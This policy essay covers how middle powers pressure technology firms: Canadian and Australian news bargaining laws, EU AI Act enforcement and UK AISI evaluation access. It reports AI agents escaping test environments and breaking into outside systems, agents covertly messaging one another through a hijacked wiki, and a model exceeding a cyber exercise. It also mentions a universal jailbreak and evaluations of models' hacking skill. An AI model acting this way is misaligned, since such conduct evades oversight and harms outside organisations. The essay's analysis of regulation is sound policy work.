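The company would pay a single country if it were sure that no other country would ask. If it expects others to follow, it blocks news in the first country to deter them. If all six ask together, there are no others to deter, so it pays. A coalition can therefore win a demand that no member would win alone, even though the company's total cost is just the sum of its costs in each country.

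Meta had reason to think this way in 2023, when California was considering a similar law and Meta was threatening to remove news there too. Such a threat may have worked in New Zealand, where the government put a similar bill on hold in December 2024, two months after Google said it would stop linking to New Zealand news if the bill passed. But asking together helps only if blocking news costs the company more than paying for it. Blocking news in Canada seems to have cost Meta almost nothing, so if six countries had made Canada's demand together, Meta might have blocked news in all six.

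### Australia makes leaving more expensive

In August 2026 Australia's parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge that applies whether or not a platform carries news. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* describes it as fixing the loophole that let platforms escape the code by withdrawing news.

The charge is 2.75% of a company's digital advertising revenue in Australia. It applies to large social media and search services whose corporate group earns more than A$250 million a year from such advertising, according to the law firm JWS's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026). Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn are expected to owe it. A platform can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news groups. The charge falls by A$1.50 for each dollar the platform pays a large group and by A$2 for each dollar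 it pays a small or medium-sized one.

A platform with A$1 billion of advertising revenue would owe a charge of A$27.5 million. It could cancel the charge by paying large publishers about A$18.3 million or small publishers A$13.75 million, so refusing to deal with large publishers costs 50% more than paying them. Deals with any one group can cancel at most a quarter of the charge, which prevents a platform from cancelling the whole charge through deals with News Corp alone. Any charge the government collects also goes to news businesses.

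Like the fine in the four-state example, the charge costs more than complying but far less than the market is worth. Meta can still remove news, but that would save it nothing. To avoid the charge without signing deals, it would have to give up most of its advertising business in Australia. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) describes the charge as a price on refusing to negotiate. It is too early to tell whether Meta will pay it or sign new deals. The law took effect on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year (Australian Taxation Office, *News bargaining incentive*).

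Publishers disagreed about how to divide the money. In early August the government lowered the cap on one outlet's share of a platform's charge from 25% to 17%. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the businesses employing the most journalists, and the government restored the 25% cap, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

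The new design leaves Australia exposed to American retaliation. Meta warned in June that the charge broke Australia's trade agreement with the United States and could bring an American response (Constantin 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). The lobby group CCIA argued in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the agreement forbids a government from making a tax advantage depend on buying domestic content, and it urged American officials to prepare trade measures. Some Republicans were already calling for retaliation against what they called a "loser country" (Gao 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

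### Withholding one model from one country

A frontier developer would find it harder to withdraw its models from a country than Meta found it to withdraw news, because the models are what it sells. In this respect Claude or ChatGPT is more like Google's search engine. But a developer can stay in a country and offer less there, by selling last year's model, releasing the new one a few months late, or leaving out one feature, such as the ability to operate a user's computer. Companies have already delayed some AI launches in Europe.

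Partial withdrawal makes a coalition's threat much weaker. In the four-state example, each state brought the developer a profit of 20 and the safety test cost 30, so two states acting together were enough to make it accept the test. Suppose the developer withholds only its new model, and enough customers keep using the old one that it still earns 15 in each state. It then loses only 5 per state by refusing the test, or 20 if all four states act together, so it refuses. It would take seven such states to make it accept.

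How much the developer keeps depends on its rivals. Canadians who missed news on Facebook could not switch to another network with all the same friends on it, but a company can move from one AI model to another fairly easily. If a competitor has accepted the test and is selling its newest model, a developer that offers only an old one could lose most of the 20. Microsoft's offer to Australia in 2021 put Google in a similar position. If every leading developer refuses the test, customers have no better model to switch to. A developer also loses less by withholding its newest model while computing power is scarce.

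Meta's news block mainly hurt publishers, the group the law was meant to help, and most users hardly noticed. If a developer withheld a model, the complaints would come from businesses whose foreign competitors have it, and those businesses would probably blame the government's safety rule.

On the other hand, when a developer withholds an untested model, the country avoids some of the risks of using it, whereas a publisher earns nothing from a platform that carries no news. The country would still be exposed to criminals abroad who use the model to attack its computer networks.

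Fear of setting a precedent should matter less for a safety test than for news payments. Meta would have had to pay again in each country that copied Canada, whereas a developer would need to run a test only once if other countries accepted the result. Precedent would matter more if every government added its own test, or if the developer expected that conceding on testing would lead to demands about copyright or tax.

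A coalition could also copy Australia and base its charge on sales the developer does not want to give up. Suppose a developer sells A$1 billion of AI services in a country, including A$200 million from an untested new model. A 3% charge on the new model's sales would cost A$6 million and would disappear if the developer withdrew the model. If the law instead charged 3% on all local sales by any developer that had released an untested model anywhere, it would cost A$30 million and would still apply if the developer withdrew the model from that country. The developer could avoid the charge only by accepting the test or giving up the whole A$1 billion. Washington would probably object to this, as it did to the undertaxed profits rule.

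The wording would need care because AI products change quickly. Australia's law excludes search services that rely mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but covers search engines that only use them to summarise results. Google is moving its search engine towards AI answers, so there may soon be disputes over whether the law, passed in August 2026, still covers the company's main product.

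## The European Union's AI rules and the Brussels effect

The European Union comes closer than any other group of countries to the coalition in the four-state example. Its 27 members share one market, one law on AI and, for the most capable models, one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

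The EU's arrangement avoids several problems that break up looser coalitions. Germany cannot exempt a developer from the AI Act in return for a data centre, and a member that wanted to escape the rules would have to leave the EU. The law fixes the maximum fine, so ministers do not have to agree on a new threat for each dispute.

Member states disagreed while writing the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies building foundation models, the large models on which other products run, should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final Act, passed in 2024, kept binding duties but left much of the detail to a code.

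### The three demands in EU law

Every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

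The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from developers and campaigners. The chairs of the safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has the legal duties and must show the Commission another way of meeting them.

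Signatories promise that qualified outsiders will test a new model before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process. This makes sense for a small update, though the developer makes the comparison itself. The second applies if the developer looked for evaluators early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. This exception will be easy to use as long as qualified evaluators are scarce. Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access after release to the version with the fewest safeguards, including its reasoning traces where they exist.

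The Commission can also examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the weights, the source code and every kind of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. CCIA Europe, an industry group, had tried to narrow these powers. Its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) argued that safety testers should preferably work through an API, the ordinary connection that customers' software uses, but the Commission kept the wider list.

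The Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets a deadline in days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
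| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The law firm BCLP highlights the two-day and five-day limits, which are much shorter than California's usual 15 days. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The safety conditions are looser. A signatory must write a risk framework that sets out in advance how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and send the AI Office a report on each new model. But the developer chooses the thresholds and doesn't need permission to release, so the Commission can't stop a release by withholding approval, as a medicines regulator can. To stop one, the Commission has to find at least an apparent breach of the Act and issue an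 order. In urgent cases it can do this before it opens formal proceedings.

### Who signed the Code

About two dozen companies had signed the whole Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

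The EU therefore got most leading American developers, including one hostile to much of the Act, to sign a text about outside tests and incident reports. They may have signed partly because the safety chapter required little change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published risk frameworks before the Code existed, so signing partly meant continuing what they were already doing. The deadlines and the reports to a regulator were a bigger change.

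### Which European rules spread

Companies often follow EU rules outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and argued that the EU could set rules for the world without other countries' cooperation. The term covers both companies choosing to apply European rules worldwide (the "de facto" effect) and other governments passing similar laws (the "de jure" effect).

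Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions for the de facto effect: a large market, a capable regulator, the political will to write strict rules, customers who can't move out of the rules' reach, and a product that companies don't want to make in several versions. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, use a similar list to forecast how far the AI Act would spread. Their paper came out three months before ChatGPT, when the Act was still a proposal.

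Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish a market's absolute size from its share of a company's worldwide sales. A market that is large in absolute terms keeps companies from leaving, and no leading American developer has left the EU because of the Act. A market that makes up a large share of a company's sales also encourages the company to sell the European version of its product everywhere. The EU is weaker on this second measure. Countries outside the United States together provided only about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the EU provided just part of that.

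The regulator has few staff for the job. The unit exercising the new powers had 36 people when those powers began, according to the technology news site The Next Web. A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. They pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited experts from the leading developers by paying more and hiring faster. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

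The EU has been willing to write strict rules, and its duties for frontier models remain heavier than California's. Bradford notes that investors can move money away from a strict regulator, but consumers can't easily relocate. The same is true of institutional customers such as hospitals. Developers can move their laboratories more easily, and most frontier developers already train their models outside the EU. A rule about what they sell in Europe is therefore harder to avoid than one about how they train.

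Bradford considers the last condition, that a product is costly to divide into versions for different markets, the most useful for predicting where the effect will appear. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it mainly where complying meant changing a product early in its development, since the company would then have to maintain two versions from that point on. Frontier models meet this condition in some respects. A developer spends heavily to train one model and sells it everywhere, so Canadians can learn something about the model they use from a European test of it. A company also can't protect the weights from theft only in Europe. But it can easily vary filters, features and release dates by country, much as Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 different safeguards.

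Evaluation and security rules should therefore spread more easily than conditions on release. Evidence since 2022 only partly supports this, because the rules Siegmann and Anderljung emphasized most have not yet taken effect.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies would apply the rules for some "high-risk" uses, such as medical devices and managing workers, outside Europe | Untested, because the EU has postponed these rules |
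| Foundation models might see an effect too, especially if the EU added rules for them | The EU added the rules. Leading developers have company-wide safety frameworks, but several had them before |
| Other governments would copy parts of the Act | South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models. Japan passed a law without penalties |
| Copying was unlikely by the US federal government but plausible in California | California passed its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. Congress has passed nothing comparable |

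It's hard to tell how much of this Europe caused. Like the Code, California's law requires risk frameworks and incident reports. But Californian legislators had been working on frontier AI since early 2024, and both texts drew on what companies had already published. South Korea had its own reasons to regulate AI.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways EU rules influence other countries' laws. A government may use EU law as a template. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby at home for their rivals to face the same rules. The EU can also make trade easier for countries whose rules match its own.

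Companies' voluntary compliance only partly helps other middle powers. If Anthropic fixes a fault because of a European test, Canadians benefit without having passed a law. But the model reports and incident reports go to the AI Office, which has to protect business secrets, and Canada would need its own law or an agreement with Brussels to see them. The chairs of the safety chapter urged the AI Office to use what it learns to work much more closely with other governments.

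### The Commission starts asking questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets another request and can then face a fine.

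By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over actual incidents.

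Another case tested the reporting duty. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company also sent the Commission a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met a deadline. A deadline may not have applied, because the Code's deadlines depend on harm or a security breach, and the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

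By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that left their test environments. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

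Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

A fine would probably take some time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The 3% ceiling applies to the previous financial year's turnover, so the timing affects how much a company could owe. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum in 2027 would be at least $1 billion.

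Even the larger sum would be small compared with the European market. If the EU provided half of Anthropic's foreign revenue, or a sixth of its total revenue, then 3% of worldwide revenue would equal 18% of its EU sales, or about two months' worth. A sum that size would give a developer a reason to comply but little reason to leave the EU market.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

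The planned investigations face a legal problem because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Anselm Küsters of the German think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, since OpenAI was running an internal test with an unreleased model. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation investigators, by contrast, examine accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones.

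There are also arguments that the exemption does not apply. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI says that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible, so this argument may cover only part of the incident. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as trials that a developer has planned.

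The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that view, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers, including those in the United States, that the Act's exemptions don't cover all of their work. That warning is general, though, and doesn't settle what happens when a commercial test goes wrong.

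The Commission may find it easier to act when a developer releases its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic have to assess the risks of any new model they sell in Europe, and signatories have agreed to take earlier serious incidents into account. The Commission could then ask whether the company had learned from the escape, without having to show that the original test broke the law. This would not cover a model that the company never sells.

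### Delayed launches, visa bans and postponed rules

Companies have shown that they can offer less in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, roughly half a year late. Meta went further by not licensing some of its Llama models that can interpret images to people and companies based in the EU.

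These delays provide little evidence of how developers would respond to safety tests, because they came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the companies mostly blamed privacy or competition law. They do show that AI developers can partly withdraw from a market, as Meta did in Canada. A safety regulator might even want a short delay for testing, but a long one would make European businesses press for weaker rules.

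American pressure has so far focused on the EU's other digital laws. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations. That December the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. American trade officials then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI among them. A week later the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

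Unlike the tariffs used in tax disputes, which spread their cost across an economy, each visa ban falls on one person who helped to write or enforce a rule. Breton had left office when he was banned, but his successors could expect the same treatment. Trump's investigation into EU fines on technology companies, announced in July 2026, also means that the first fine under the AI Act would probably bring heavier US retaliation.

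The EU has meanwhile postponed a large part of the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), rules for high-risk uses of AI, which were due to apply from August 2026, now begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028. American complaints were one cause of the delay. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause.

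Those executives wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too, but the EU did not agree. The duties for frontier developers began on time, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU relaxed rules that affected many European companies but kept the safety duties that affected a few mostly American ones. This made political sense in Europe, but it also makes it easier for Washington to describe the remaining rules as aimed at American companies.

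### Leicht's objection to regulation from abroad

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can influence frontier developers through their laws. Leicht argues that such regulation works best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials settle the details quietly, companies build the rules into their routines, and the arrangement is hard to undo by the time anyone objects. Leicht thinks this may explain the success of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But this approach gets harder each time, and presidents and prime ministers now have opinions about AI. If a European rule became a real burden, a developer could ask the US government to help it avoid the rule.

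Leicht also sees harm in trying. In the United States, people who want AI regulation have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas. European governments would be using up scarce influence in Washington for a benefit that mostly goes to the rest of the world.

The tax dispute, in which the United States won its companies an exemption from the minimum tax, supports much of this. The visa bans and the July investigation also fit the claim that Washington now watches European rules closely.

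Events since August 2026 fit Leicht's argument less well. Leicht considered serious enforcement unlikely if it became burdensome, but the Commission has publicly questioned the two best-known American developers at a time of great political attention. It also kept its broad powers of access despite the industry's objections. Leicht did not account for the possibility that attention could help the regulator. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems, it became harder for developers to portray questions about containment as European fussiness.

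So far, though, the developers have only had to supply documents and reports, which costs them little. The Commission has not fined anyone or ordered a change to a model under these rules. Leicht's claim is about what happens when compliance becomes expensive, and a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would be its first proper test.

Leicht also doubts whether the European rules add much to California's SB 53, which binds most of the same companies and comes from their home state. The two sets of rules differ more than Leicht suggests.

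| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Signatories promise them, with two exceptions | The developer only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Regulator's own access to the model | Up to the access that the developer's staff have | None |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | The developer sends regular summaries of its risk assessments |
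| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power to order a model off the market | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

California goes further than the EU on internal use, where the EU's powers are most doubtful. Otherwise, the EU's biggest additions are the Commission's powers to examine a model and to stop sales. Until the Commission uses them, the practical difference is modest, as Leicht argues, and consists mainly of shorter deadlines and a promise of outside tests.

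Even so, SB 53 does not give foreign governments what they are asking for. Developers send their incident reports to California's emergency office, which has no obligations to the EU, Japan or Canada. The law is also vulnerable at home, where Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. The European duties would still apply if a court or Congress blocked SB 53.

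## Evaluation access by agreement: the UK and the network of AI institutes

Britain has no law like the EU's AI Act and cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Yet its AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department, was testing unreleased American models about two years before the European Commission could demand one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but points out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, it became clear that AISI also depends on the US government's goodwill.

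### What developers promised at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they agreed that the most advanced models needed testing before and after release. Britain changed the institute's name in 2025.

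The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), does not require companies to open their models to governments, though many people took it as a promise to do so. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", which left most frontier models to the United States. They also planned to share results, where they safely could, with other countries where the model would be used.

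In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the UK institute a model to test before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately. But in June, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Later that year, British and American government testers jointly examined an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1.

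Companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu and the Emirati firm G42, agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. Each company would specify in its framework which risks it considered intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They would consult "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate" when setting the thresholds, but foreign governments again had no defined role.

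METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, though xAI had published only a draft. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories that missed the deadline. Checking whether a company has stayed within its thresholds is much harder than checking whether it has published a framework, because the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the framework.

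The best-known complaint about compliance concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google told Time magazine that AISI had received the model only after its release. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google but had no power to penalize it.

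### What AISI does with a model

AISI has since signed memoranda with several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These are statements of intent, mostly about joint research, and do not guarantee AISI a set number of days of access to each new model.

The access has sometimes been deep. During 2025 OpenAI gave AISI versions of its systems with some safeguards removed, along with internal policies and the reasoning of its automated safety monitors. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards in response. Anthropic restructured part of its defences after British and American testers found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. These changes are the clearest evidence that the arrangement has made products safer.

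AISI's most widely noticed evaluation was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and kept from general sale because of its skill at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

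The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get better results.

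But the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether a well-defended system would withstand an attack. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

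A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on the first simulation could be luck, given so few attempts, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI evidently received more than one version of Mythos, so it could follow the model's progress. It has published similar work on OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

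Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos, so AISI's findings did not cause that decision. The findings were mainly useful to people outside the company. Anthropic's warnings about its own product could have been marketing, and some security experts thought fears of mass hacking were overstated. AISI gave governments and businesses an independent measurement, stated its limits, and advised them on basic defences such as installing updates.

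AISI did not publish how long it had Mythos Preview or on what terms. More is known about its permissions for a later model, Mythos 5, because a test of that model went wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

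AISI reported the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and it was ready to resume most of its work, as the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The test was useful because it exposed behaviour that both Anthropic and AISI then investigated, but it also showed that an evaluator with deep access can put outsiders at risk. A developer could reasonably ask whether a newer institute, with fewer specialists than AISI, could contain such a model.

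### Why developers agree

In the four-state example, a safety test cost the developer 30 and brought it nothing, while each state was worth 20 to it. AISI's tests give the developer useful findings. If those findings were worth 25, the net cost would fall to 5, and a single state could get the developer to accept the test by threatening a modest fine. If they were worth more than 30, the developer would agree without any threat.

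That seems close to the British case. AISI employs people whom the developers would like to hire, and it charges the companies nothing. Its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so they can draw on secret information about how hostile states attack networks. A company cannot easily get that knowledge elsewhere. A favourable assessment from a respected government body also helps a developer reassure customers.

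Developers may also have cooperated with AISI to make regulation look unnecessary. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. That threat has mostly not materialised. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

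A government that gets access by being useful to developers will mostly get to run the tests that developers also want. Both sides gain when AISI finds a flaw in a safeguard that the company can patch before launch. But the British arrangement doesn't require a developer to accept a test that might delay the launch by three months, and AISI can only recommend a delay.

### Washington asks for first look

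Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

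An American official told Politico that the aim of the request was to secure US systems before foreign partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the official giving a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and, as described, was not a legal order, but Anthropic appears to have complied.

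Washington also needed AISI less than before. In 2024, AISI was one of the few government bodies in the world that could test a frontier model properly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the US government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, so US developers could get a government assessment of their models at home.

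The White House dropped its request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) saw this as a softer American stance on international safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. No public threat or joint demand by other countries seems to have played a part. Britain shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country, so Kenya or even France could not count on the same result.

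### How other governments got Mythos

Most governments that received Mythos got it by joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations search their own software for weaknesses. A member can use Mythos to find and fix flaws in a tax office's computers, for example. This access is valuable, but it makes members users of the model rather than evaluators like AISI.

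In April the German technology site Heise, citing Politico, reported that only one of eight European cybersecurity agencies, Germany's BSI, had been in contact with Anthropic, and that contact was limited to talks. By contrast, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed on 2 June that his government had access to Mythos through its cyber security centre (Global News, *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says*, 2026). On the same day Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

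Japan's government and several of its banks were in that group. Three weeks earlier, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, had heard about it from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (Jiji Press, 2026). Anthropic had signed a cooperation memorandum with Japan's AI safety institute when it opened its Tokyo office, but the news about Mythos came from the American government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models.

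The EU waited longest for access. The Next Web reported that Commission officials met Anthropic four or five times after the April announcement, made little progress and flew to San Francisco to press their case. In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. The two sides then argued for months about the scope of that access, and in June a US order temporarily cut off foreign users. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only and without the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

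| Government | Access to a Mythos model | Time since April announcement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI, April 2026 | within the month | evaluating the model's ability to attack networks |
| Canada | cyber security centre, by 2 June | 8 weeks | protecting government systems |
| Japan | government and banks, by 2 June | 8 weeks | cyber defence |
| European Union | ENISA, by 10 September | 22 weeks | defensive use |
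| Germany | talks only, as of April | – | – |

Anthropic's caution about a dangerous model explains some of these delays, but competition between developers also mattered. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had offered the EU an earlier model in the spring, while Anthropic was still negotiating.

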